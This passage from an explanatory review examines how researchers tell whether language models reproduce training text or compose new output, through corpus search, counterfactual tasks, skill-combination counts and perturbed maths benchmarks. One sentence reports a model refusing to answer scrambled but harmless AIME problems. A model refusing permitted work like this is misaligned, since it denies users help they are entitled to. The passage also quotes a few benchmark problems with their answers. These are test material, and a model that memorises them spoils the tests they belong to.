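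In a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds. The documents it finds are often only loosely related to the response. An expert rated the relevance of an early version's results on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document in each list averaged 1.90, and the top five averaged 1.43.

Two of the case studies concern outputs that could pass for original. OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. OLMo also solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. One step of its solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears word for word in the data from its last phase of training. This match does not show how the model determined that the problem required this number, and a model that worked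 the number out would write much the same line.

### How often models reproduce training text

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how much models copy from their training data when nobody is trying to make them. They wrote SimpleTrace, an open program that runs OLMoTrace's search on large batches of text, and used it to check 200,000 outputs from three models whose full training data is public: OLMo 3, an English model called Comma, and a version of Comma trained further, mostly on Danish text. The table gives the share of outputs that contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the corpus. The ranges cover four pairings of a model with a corpus.

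| Prompt | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence from a source similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| None | 1.9–41.4% |

The 41.4 per cent figure is for OLMo 3. Most of what the models copied without a prompt was boilerplate. Of 100 matching outputs that the researchers inspected for OLMo 3, 72 were coding exercises and code, and about half of Comma's were licences and code. Repetition in the corpus does not explain all of the copying, because 6.6 per cent of Comma's unprompted outputs still contained a long match when we count only passages that occur once in the corpus.

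Short matches are much weaker evidence of copying. None of the researchers' prompt sentences appeared in full in the corpora, but they shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with them on average, and in one case 49. "I'm going on an adventure" is about seven tokens long, so we would expect a match of that length even if the model had copied nothing.

A request for a drawing of a unicorn is more like an everyday sentence than like the first lines of a training document, which suggests that a long verbatim copy would be unusual. But the study covered only base models, which haven't had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, and that training could raise or lower the rate. SimpleTrace also doesn't detect paraphrases, so these figures don't measure adaptation.

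### Sources that an exact search misses

Suppose that the corpus contains the head and horn from the invented unicorn code in the previous section:

```latex
\fill[pink] (2,1.2) ellipse (0.5 and 0.4);
\fill[yellow] (1.9,1.55) -- (2.1,1.55) -- (2,2.1) -- cycle;
```

Someone asks a model for a large blue unicorn, and it writes:

```latex
\fill[blue] (4,2.4) ellipse (1 and 0.8);
\fill[orange] (3.8,3.1) -- (4.2,3.1) -- (4,4.2) -- cycle;
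```

The model has clearly adapted the source by doubling every number and changing both colours. If we count each command, word, number and punctuation mark as one token, 28 of the 40 tokens are the same and in the same order. But the longest unbroken matches are only four tokens, such as the ending `) -- cycle;`, which occurs in very many TikZ files. When more than ten documents contain a span, OLMoTrace picks ten at random, so it would almost certainly not show the real source.

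A program could replace every number and colour with a placeholder before comparing. The two drawings would then match completely, but so would any other drawing of an ellipse followed by a triangle.

Renaming has the same effect on ordinary program code. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) took fragments from real code files and gave each frequently used name a 20 per cent chance of being swapped for a random string. They then tried to find each fragment's source among 100,000 files. Their own method first uses a neural network to pick the 100 most similar files. It then samples five-character runs from the code and ranks those files by how many of the sampled runs they share with the fragment. A new name changes only some of the runs. In the table, a method would score 100 if it always ranked the true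 source first and 50 if it always ranked it second.

| Length of fragment in tokens | OLMoTrace | Gurioli and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 120 | 53.4 | 95.4 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace did better on fragments of seven tokens because these rarely contain a renamed word. In longer fragments, the new names break the text into short pieces that many files share. The comparison is probably a little unfair to OLMoTrace, since the other method's scores seem to come from a test in which only half the fragments had new names. But this cannot explain much of the gap, because when Gurioli and colleagues raised the chance of replacing a name from 10 to 60 per cent, their method's average score fell only from 72.6 to 68.6.

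Other search tools allow for changed words. The one that Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, built covers 1.4 trillion tokens and nearly always answers within 0.3 seconds. It represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses have similar lists. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the similarities between the words of a query and the words in the same positions of a passage, the similarity of the passage as a whole is

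$$1 - \log_{\beta}\Big(1 + \sum_i \big(\beta^{\,1-c_i} - 1\big)\Big), \qquad \beta = 10{,}000$$

For example, the similarity is 0.63 between "gold" and "bronze" and 0.85 between "medal" and "medals". The formula gives 0.62 for "gold medal" and "bronze medals", just below the score of the less similar pair. The tool also allows added or missing words, with a smaller penalty for words like "the" than for informative ones. To save time, it builds candidate phrases one word at a time and drops each one as soon as it no longer occurs in the corpus. Yoneda and colleagues used it to find test questions in training corpora that exact searches had missed.

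This kind of search works best when most words have a close counterpart in the same order, because one badly matched pair of words lowers the whole score. It will probably miss a source that the model has translated or thoroughly rephrased, including an SVG unicorn rewritten in TikZ.

Models can reproduce a text that no single document contains in readable form. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, who ran the experiment with deleted passages described earlier, also made up to 2,000 damaged copies of a text of about 1,000 characters. In the most damaged version, they replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones. After further training on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original word for word. The experiment shows that a model can combine fragments from many documents that an exact search would not link, although such copies are unlikely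 to be found on the web.

A more ordinary version of the problem is that some near-duplicates remained in the corpus after the researchers' deletions. They randomly sampled deleted passages that their retrained models could still complete, and for each one they found a text that differed by fewer than 20 single-token edits. When they used a much stricter filter, which removed any text sharing five tokens in a row with a memorised passage, the retrained models completed only about 1 per cent of the passages.

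The search also has no right answer when an output generalises from many training examples, because it then has no single source. Gurioli and colleagues left out code with added, deleted or rewritten statements because it may be either a reworking of one source or a generalisation from many.

### Copying in generated TikZ code

Belouadi and colleagues measured copying in TikZ code by splitting the code for each drawing into runs of one to ten tokens and counting how many were missing from the training data. They applied this to GPT-4, Claude 2 and two models they had trained on their own TikZ dataset, and to drawings by people for comparison. People repeat code too, because the code for every ellipse begins in much the same way.

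The models' code was less novel than human-written code for sequences of up to three tokens, but more novel for sequences of more than six. Over 80 per cent of the models' nine- and ten-token sequences did not occur in the training data. Earlier research had found the same pattern in models that were not copying their training data, so Belouadi and colleagues concluded that memorisation was not much of a problem in any of the models.

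This is good evidence against wholesale recitation by the two models that the researchers trained on TikZ. It is weaker evidence for GPT-4 and Claude 2, because their training data is secret and the researchers can only have compared their outputs with drawings collected for the study. GPT-4 and Claude 2 also copied long stretches of the captions in their prompts into the drawings. Copied text counts as novel if the training data doesn't contain it.

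The measure cannot rule out adaptation for any of the models. For example, none of the 32 nine-token runs in the blue head and horn above occurs in the pink original, so the drawing is completely novel by this measure.

### What a match proves and what a failed search proves

A match shows that a text was available to the model, but not that the model used it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the response. For example, a corpus may contain the line "48213 + 7768 = 55981" even though the model gets the answer by carrying digits. A failed search does not show that an output is novel, because the source may be in the corpus in a form the search cannot recognise.

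The example of GPT-4's unicorn shows how much each result should change an observer's mind. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the corpus held useful near neighbours. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, the drawing then leaves her with a probability of 0.49 that GPT-4 can compose. If a search finds a near neighbour, the probability that one exists rises to 1. If the search finds nothing, the new probability depends on d, the chance that the search would have found a near neighbour that was there:

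$$P(\text{neighbour} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.5\,(1-d)}{0.5\,(1-d) + 0.5} = \frac{1-d}{2-d}$$

| Result of the search | Probability of a near neighbour | Probability of composition after the drawing |
|---|---|---|
| No search made | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Near neighbour found | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Nothing found, d = 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Nothing found, d = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.79 |

A search that finds nothing is real evidence of composition if the search is thorough, but almost none if it would miss most near neighbours. The share it would find, d, therefore matters as much as the result. Researchers can estimate d by hiding altered copies of known files in a corpus and counting how many the search finds, much as Gurioli and colleagues did with renamed code. Finding a near neighbour makes composition less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model that can compose might have produced the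 output without using that neighbour.

### Performance and frequency in the corpus

Instead of looking for the source of one output, researchers can ask whether a model does better on questions whose subject matter is more common in its corpus. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, did this with Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile. For each task, they paired phrases from the questions with related phrases from the answers. They then counted the documents that contain both and divided by the count for the question's phrase:

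$$P(\text{answer phrase} \mid \text{question phrase}) = \frac{C(\text{both phrases})}{C(\text{question phrase})}$$

To take an invented example, if "capital of Australia" occurs 1,000 times and 700 documents contain it together with "Canberra", the estimate is 0.7. The researchers use the term "distributional memorisation" for cases where the model's probabilities rise and fall with these estimates. They measured this as a rank correlation, which is 1 if the probabilities and the estimates put all the phrase pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

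The correlation was strongest for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where it exceeded 0.35 for three-word phrases. It was above 0.25 for knowledge-focused questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The researchers found no significant correlation for translation or school mathematics problems. Larger models' translations also contained more pairs of phrases that never occur together in any document of The Pile.

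This fits the idea that trivia depends on recall and translation depends on something more general. However, a correlation with frequency does not establish copying. Translation accuracy also rose with the number of related phrase pairs. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may generalise better when it has more relevant text to learn from, as in the earlier case of arithmetic with common numbers. Common subjects may also be easier, in which case frequency and accuracy would rise together even if neither affected the other.

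The lack of a correlation in mathematics is also weak evidence of reasoning. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the problems, so the researchers compared frequency with how closely the models' working resembled a correct solution. Counting pairs of short phrases may also miss copying in a solution with several steps, because a model could copy the structure of a worked example and change all the names and numbers.

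As a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a task's instructions in wording that was either more or less common in the corpus. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia answered 28.7 per cent of the trivia questions correctly with the more common wording and 23.2 per cent with the less common wording. In mathematics, the results were 2.7 and 2.8 per cent respectively. The trivia result shows that familiar wording helps, but it does not show which documents the answers came from. Researchers can investigate that by estimating the effect of individual documents with influence functions, or by changing the corpus and training again.

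### Testing models with closed training data

For a model like GPT-4, outsiders can only search the web and study how the model behaves. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did both with 513 MMLU questions. They first searched the web for each question and flagged it if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30 per cent of the question's eight-word runs. They flagged 13.8 per cent of the questions. The web is only a rough substitute for a training corpus, because a company may have left a page out of the corpus or the page may be newer than the model.

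They then tested whether six models could fill in missing parts of the questions. In one test, they hid a wrong answer option, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the exact text of the hidden one. The idea is that a model can use knowledge of the subject to work out the right answer, but not the examiner's wording of a wrong one. In the other test, they blanked out the longest content word in the question.

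| Model | Hidden option, exact | Hidden option, at least half the tokens | Missing word, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6% | 37.6% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9% | 43.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4% | 42.7% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Average of all six | 14.2% | 45.8% | 47.4% |

Reddy M and Karmakar count a question as memorised if a model recovers the missing word or at least half of the hidden option, which gives an average of 72.5 per cent. This is almost certainly far too high, because their baseline is random guessing. A good language model can often fill in a blank in a sentence it has never seen, since it was trained to predict words from context. It can often guess wrong options too. If three options are 2, 4 and 8, the fourth may well be 16, and some questions offer the four combinations of "true" and "false" for two statements, so any three determine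 the last. A proper baseline would be the same models' scores on new questions of the same kind. The exact matches for hidden options are the strongest evidence of memorisation among these results, but without that baseline we can't know how many of them are guesses.

The row for DeepSeek-R1 also looks wrong. The researchers explain it as a special kind of memorisation, in which the model stores questions in fragments, but it is more likely that the scoring program could not extract short answers from the model's long responses. A model that can recover most of a hidden option should be able to fill in at least one of 513 missing words. In another of their experiments, DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29 per cent of ordinary four-option questions correctly, close to chance and far below the other five models.

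Exposure to a test also doesn't mean that a model relies on having seen it. Djiré and colleagues measured how sharply code models get worse when a prompt is changed slightly, and the models scored low on this measure for two coding benchmarks that many researchers suspect have leaked into training data.

If a model reveals its probabilities, Tiwari and colleagues offer a different test, which they call prior-aware memorisation. It asks whether a continuation depends on the specific text before it. Take a passage from the training corpus and split it into a prefix p and a continuation s. The passage counts as memorised if

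$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > r$$

The first condition requires the model to be reasonably likely to produce the continuation. For continuations of 50 tokens, the researchers set m at 0.0001. The second condition compares this probability with P(s), the average probability of the same continuation after 5,000 random passages from the training data. "John Doe" is fairly likely after many different texts, so its ratio is low. The researchers set r separately for each model, using text known to be easy to predict.

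This takes much less computation than measuring counterfactual memorisation, because it needs no retraining. The researchers did retrain small models to compare the two measures on 50 Wikipedia passages, and found a correlation of 0.71. The test also picked out unusual text. The highest-scoring passage they list, a line of code that mentions a "South Atlantic Sea Zone", had a single result in a web search. The researchers also used a separate set of passages that each occur only once in The Pile. Of those the model could reproduce, the test classified about 40 per cent as common text.

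The method's results depend on where the researchers set r, and they have tested it only on base models. It also needs random samples of text similar to the training data, which are hard to get if that data is secret. As with counterfactual memorisation, a model may still be recalling text that the test doesn't count as memorised, such as "America" after "United States of".

The bigger problem for judging ability is that the test also classifies correct calculation as memorisation. Suppose the line "48213 + 7768 = 55981" is in the corpus and the model has learned to add. It might give the answer a probability of 0.9 after "48213 + 7768 =" and one in a million after a random passage. The ratio is then 900,000, so the test would classify the answer as memorised. Counterfactual memorisation gives the right result here, as shown by the earlier score of 0.05 for models that can add.

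## Changing the task to see whether performance holds

Researchers who cannot search a model's training data can change the task instead. They alter something that a stored answer depends on, keep the required skill and difficulty as close to the original as they can, and measure how the model's performance changes. A model with a general procedure should do about as well as before, while one that relies on recall should do worse or keep giving the old answer.

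Changing a question can alter its meaning or preserve it, and a model that relies on recall should respond differently in each case, as *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains for mathematics problems. If a problem about 10 apples now mentions 12, a model that recalls the solution may still give the old answer, which is now wrong, whereas a model that calculates should give a new one. If only the wording changes, a model that calculates should still get the problem right, but a model that had memorised it may no longer recognise it. So an unchanged answer is evidence of recall if the numbers have changed, but of calculation if only the wording has.

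### Adding in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 familiar tasks and on versions with one rule changed, which they call counterfactual tasks. In one such task, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9 instead of base 10.

Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, so nine is written 10. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, we first add 7 and 2 to get nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is also nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again, which gives 100. Someone who ignores the base gets 89, which is not a base-9 number because it contains the digit 9. Wu and colleagues used only sums whose answers differ from those in base 10, so a recalled base-10 answer never counted as correct.

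A model could also fail because it had not taken in the new rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues gave each model a number and asked for the next one in the same base. In base 9, for example, 18 is followed by 20. Half of the 200 questions used numbers ending in the base's highest digit and half used numbers ending in 0, so a model that always carried or never carried would get half of them wrong. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent.

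| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, answered directly | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Sums, worked step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Which number comes next | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9, so misunderstanding the rule explains only a small part of its errors. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. That suggests practice with a base mattered more than the base's similarity to base 10.

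Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on narrow procedures that do not transfer to new conditions. This claim is weaker than saying that GPT-4 recited its answers. Recitation is unlikely to explain why GPT-4 got 83.4 per cent of four-digit sums right in base 10, since few of the 81 million possible pairs are likely to be in any corpus. GPT-4 had more probably learned to carry but used a memorised table of one-digit sums in which 7 + 2 is always 9. People who learn addition at school do much the same. In base 9 that table gives wrong digits, so each column may need an extra step.

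The results with worked examples support this reading. Sixteen examples, too few to contain the answers to a thousand different sums, raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent. GPT-4 could evidently apply carrying in a new base, though less reliably than in base 10.

On some of the other tasks, the drop in performance is harder to explain by extra difficulty. In one, Wu and colleagues swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops on a chessboard, left the rules of movement unchanged, and asked GPT-4 whether four-move openings were legal. GPT-4 could correctly identify where every piece started, but its accuracy fell from 87.8 to 53.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In another, GPT-4 wrote programs in an invented version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. Its success rate on programs affected by the change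 fell from 82.5 to 40.5 per cent.

### Drawing objects upside down

Wu and colleagues also had the models draw 100 objects, chosen from emoji, by writing code in Processing, a programming language for graphics. The models also had to draw the same objects flipped upside down or rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. They were not allowed to use commands that rotate a whole picture, so they had to work out new coordinates for each shape. The researchers turned the drawings back, and people judged whether each one matched its object. Drawings of objects with a usual way up, such as houses, also had to have the correct orientation.

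The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's drawings that people accepted when it worked step by step.

| | Normal | Flipped | Rotated 90° | Rotated 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 86.0 | 51.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Objects with a usual way up | 93.1 | 44.0 | 21.3 | 41.2 |
| Objects without one | 76.2 | 58.0 | 69.8 | 63.3 |

To check that a model had understood the instruction, the researchers also had it draw a line at the top of the picture and flip or rotate the line too. GPT-4 placed the line correctly in 99 per cent of flipped drawings and 87 per cent of rotated ones.

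GPT-4 wrongly left some objects, including a house and a penguin, the normal way up. It turned others, including a unicorn and a cake, but drew them badly. The last row of the table shows that bad drawing was common. Ignoring the instruction would not have changed GPT-4's score for objects without a usual way up, but that score fell by 6 to 18 points, so the drawings themselves must have got worse.

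Arithmetic probably accounts for part of the loss. In the invented unicorn code used earlier, the head is centred at (2, 1.2). Rotating the picture by 180 degrees only changes the signs, which moves the head to (−2, −1.2). A quarter turn anticlockwise sends each point (x, y) to (−y, x), so the head moves to (−1.2, 2), and the width and height of its oval also swap. A model could encode a unicorn's appearance accurately and still make a mistake somewhere in twenty shapes. A useful control would be to give the model its own code for the normal drawing and have it rotate that. If it did this reliably, arithmetic would not explain its poor rotated drawings.

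The result still counts against the claim that GPT-4 worked out its original unicorn entirely from the relations between the animal's parts. A model that draws this way should be able to keep those relations when the animal is upside down. GPT-4 could do this some of the time, which is more than we would expect from recall of finished drawings, but the normal orientation clearly helped it. It may have helped even more than the test shows, because the web probably contains some rotated drawings of the same objects.

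### Newer models under changed rules

All four models in Wu and colleagues' study date from 2023. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, do much better when a prompt states a change directly. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested models on short programs and separated questions that only change a condition from those that also require inferring something hidden. In an invented example, a program adds a secret number to its input and prints 10 when the input is 3. To say what it would have printed for 5, a model must first infer that the secret number is 7, then add it to 5 to get 12.

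OpenAI's o4-mini and the open model QwQ-32B were almost perfect when they only had to follow a changed condition, but scored below 50% when they also had to infer a hidden value. Base-9 addition needs no such inference, so we expect these models to do far better at it than GPT-4 did in 2023.

More open-ended questions are still difficult for models. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six recent models on "what if" premises whose consequences they had to trace through many steps. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but every model was far from perfect, and all did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. These results are weak evidence about whether the models relied on recall, since a model could reason without copying anything and still miss an important consequence.

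### The pelican on a bicycle

Simon Willison's request for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle has become so well known that a company might be tempted to train for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison argued that he would catch such a company by asking for other creatures on other vehicles. In July 2026, the programmer Dylan Castillo ran a much larger version of this check.

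In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models, each from a different company, drew each of the 48 combinations three times, producing 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the action in each drawing from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

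The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd of 48. Pelicans ranked sixth among the eight animals, and bicycles fifth among the six vehicles. However, a low rank does not rule out special training, because a bicycle is hard to draw. It needs a frame that reaches both wheels, for instance, while a skateboard is little more than a board. Castillo therefore used a regression to separate difficulty from any advantage that one company's model had:

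$$\text{score} = \text{company} + \text{combination} + \text{company's pelican effect} + \text{company's bicycle effect} + \text{company's pair effect} + \text{error}$$

The company term measures how well a company's model draws in general, and the combination term measures how hard each of the 48 drawings is. The pelican and bicycle effects measure whether the model is unusually good at drawing either one. The pair effect is whatever advantage remains when a drawing combines the two.

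Suppose the average model scores 3.4 on the pelican and bicycle. One company's model scores 0.2 above average in general and gains another 0.1 on pelicans, but nothing extra on bicycles. We would expect it to score 3.7 on the famous pair. If it scores 4.1, its pair effect is 0.4.

None of the seven models had a statistically significant pair effect. The largest was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, with a p-value of 0.12, so chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about one time in eight. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a significant advantage of 0.27 points on bicycles in general, but Castillo ran 21 tests, three for each model, and we would expect about one false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

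The test could easily miss a modest effect. The 95 per cent confidence intervals extend about 0.6 points either way on average, because each model drew the famous pair only three times. Castillo would need roughly four times as many drawings to halve that margin.

The regression also compares each company with the average company. If all seven had trained on the pelican equally, the combination term would absorb the whole improvement and every pair effect would be zero. Only the low raw ranking is evidence against such equal training, and that ranking depends on how hard the drawing is.

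Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles face right, and no other combination faces right every time. But 60 per cent of all the drawings and 20 of the 21 pelicans on scooters also face right, so this is weak evidence of copying.

Training on SVG drawing in general is harder to detect. If a company trains its model on thousands of animals and vehicles, the model will improve on all 48 combinations, and the regression will count this as general drawing ability. Castillo notes that Google openly works on SVG drawing. Such training could teach a model to compose drawings, or it could give the model similar examples to adapt for every combination. Castillo's result is therefore good evidence against heavy training on one famous picture by any one of these companies, but it cannot show whether the models compose their drawings or adapt them.

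### Combining skills at random

A larger grid makes it less likely that the training corpus contains any particular combination. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to writing. It uses 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (arguing from "if P then Q" and P to Q), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. A program picks a topic and k skills at random, and a model has to write a text on that topic that shows all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence must show two skills.

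One request combined duelling with self-serving bias, metaphor, a statistical syllogism and common knowledge of physics. GPT-4 wrote as a duellist who was as certain of winning as of an object falling to the ground, and who would blame any loss on an uneven battlefield. It wrote four sentences instead of three, but corrected this when the researchers had it check its answer.

There are about 75 million ways to choose five skills from 100:

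$$\binom{100}{5} = \frac{100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 97 \times 96}{5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 75{,}287{,}520$$

With 100 topics, that makes about 7.5 billion possible requests. This number alone does not show that most of them are new, because Yu and colleagues allow for a corpus of 50 billion sentences. The argument also depends on how rare the skills are. If a piece of text shows a given skill with probability pₛ and is about a given topic with probability pₜ, and if these are independent, then a corpus of L pieces should contain this many that match a given request:

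$$p_s^k \times p_t \times L$$

The researchers used RedPajama, an open training corpus, to estimate upper limits of 0.0144 for pₛ, 0.0022 for pₜ and 5 × 10¹⁰ for L. They left out 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text named it. The table compares the number of matching texts these limits imply with the share of requests on which GPT-4 got full marks in at least one of three attempts.

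| Skills in the request | Matching texts expected in the corpus | GPT-4, full marks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23,000 | 95% |
| 3 | 330 | 66% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% |

The corpus should contain a match for at most 7 per cent of requests that combine five skills. GPT-4 succeeded on 12 per cent, so even if it succeeded on every request with a match, about two fifths of its successes would be new combinations. With six skills, nearly all its successes would be new combinations. Yu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had gone beyond being a "stochastic parrot", a common label for a program that only stitches together text it has seen.

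The conclusion depends heavily on the estimates. GPT-4's training corpus is secret. If it is ten times as large as assumed, the figure for five skills rises to 0.7 and the argument fails, but it still holds for six skills, where the figure rises only to 0.01. Skills may also occur together more often than chance would predict, and the researchers checked independence only for pairs. If each skill is twice as likely in a text that already has another, the figure for six skills rises 32-fold to about 0.03, still below GPT-4's 8 per cent. If both problems apply, it reaches 0.3 and the argument fails for six skills too.

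The scores are also uncertain. Out of 100 random requests, only about 39 would avoid all 17 common skills if each request combined five skills, and about 32 if each combined six. The scores of 12 and 8 per cent therefore probably represent about five and three successful requests. GPT-4 also graded its own work. The researchers spot-checked its grades but found that human graders disagreed with one another a good deal.

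Even if we accept the estimates, a model could produce an unseen combination just by adapting a text it has seen. The same figures imply that the corpus contains about 31 texts with any given five skills, counted across all topics. A model could take one about sailing and rewrite it for duelling. It could also start from one of about 24 texts that have the right topic and four of the five skills, and add the missing skill. With six skills there are fewer shortcuts, since the expected number of texts with all six, across all topics, is below one.

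Finding such a text among billions and adapting it so that it still makes sense would itself take some skill, and nothing in the study suggests that GPT-4 worked this way. But the counting argument only rules out copying a finished text. To rule out adaptation, researchers would need access to the corpus to show that even its closest texts are very different from the output.

*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) describes a more controlled design. Researchers trained models further on texts that combine up to three skills, then tested them on combinations of up to five, including skills left out of that training. The researchers therefore know exactly which combinations the added examples contained, but not what the models had seen before.

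### Altered mathematics problems

School mathematics suits such tests because a program can change the names and numbers in a problem and calculate the new answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates and made 50 versions of each. All versions of a problem require the same calculation, so a model that had mastered it should do equally well on each.

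Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than was typical for the new versions, as we would expect if some originals had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. However, the drop varied greatly between models and was negligible for GPT-4o, the best known of them.

Adding a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the fruit was unusually small, had a larger effect. Accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models match patterns without understanding the problem. A replication in March 2026 points to another explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their clauses, so the replication used new ones, and at first it found similar drops in GPT-4o and two newer models. But a second model judged only 117 of the 945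 new clauses irrelevant. Many of the others could reasonably change the answer, for example by giving a second price for the same item. With the 117 irrelevant clauses, accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. The selection may have kept the easiest clauses, but the replication shows that ambiguous questions can cause a drop.

A model may memorise a method and use it where it does not apply, which changing only the numbers in a problem cannot reveal. To test for this, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had twelve doctoral students rewrite 279 hard competition problems in two ways for *MATH-Perturb*. The simple version has a new answer but needs the same method. The hard version looks almost as similar to the original, but that method no longer works.

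In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit next to one another. There are 120 possible groups and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are picked in order, and the first must sit beside the second and the second beside the third. The second person must therefore be in the middle, which allows 20 of the 720 ordered choices, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it treated the new condition as the original one and answered 1/12.

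| Model | Original | Same method, new answer | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The two top-scoring reasoning models lost almost no accuracy when the problems changed but the method stayed the same, so they were not relying on stored answers. MetaMath-13B, an older model built for mathematics, is an example of memorisation. When only the answer changed, its accuracy fell from 32.3 to 7.3 per cent on problems from the public training set but rose slightly, from 5.2 to 7.8 per cent, on problems from the test set.

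The drops in the last column are harder to interpret because problems that need a new method are also more difficult. Huang and colleagues therefore inspected 20 errors from each of two models. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40 per cent) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25 per cent) to memorised methods. These numbers are small, but a wrong answer that would have been right for the original problem is stronger evidence of memorisation than a low score.

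Later work has altered problems in more varied ways. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) added more and more irrelevant sentences to problems, and performance fell by up to 51.55 per cent, as cited in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). The largest drop came from sentences that contained numbers, so it measures how easily a model is distracted rather than whether it had recalled the original answer.

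In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) left the mathematics unchanged but scrambled the text of AIME problems in 13 reversible ways, such as running the words backwards or zigzagging the text through a grid. The prompt described how to undo the change unless it needed no explanation. Performance fell by an average of 3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47 and 53 per cent for two of the open models. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52 per cent, mostly because it refused to answer.

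These results show that the best models of early 2026 could cope with very unfamiliar text, but not that they worked the problems out, because a model that has unscrambled a problem from the 2024 competition can still recall a solution it has seen. The large drops don't show recall either, since unscrambling letters is a separate skill that is hard for models that read text in multi-letter tokens.

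Some researchers now use such drops to label individual answers. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses a rule for problems that a model always solves in their original form. If a₀ is its accuracy on the original and a_φ its accuracy on one kind of rewrite, the rule looks at the largest drop:

$$\Delta = \max_{\phi}\,(a_0 - a_\phi)$$

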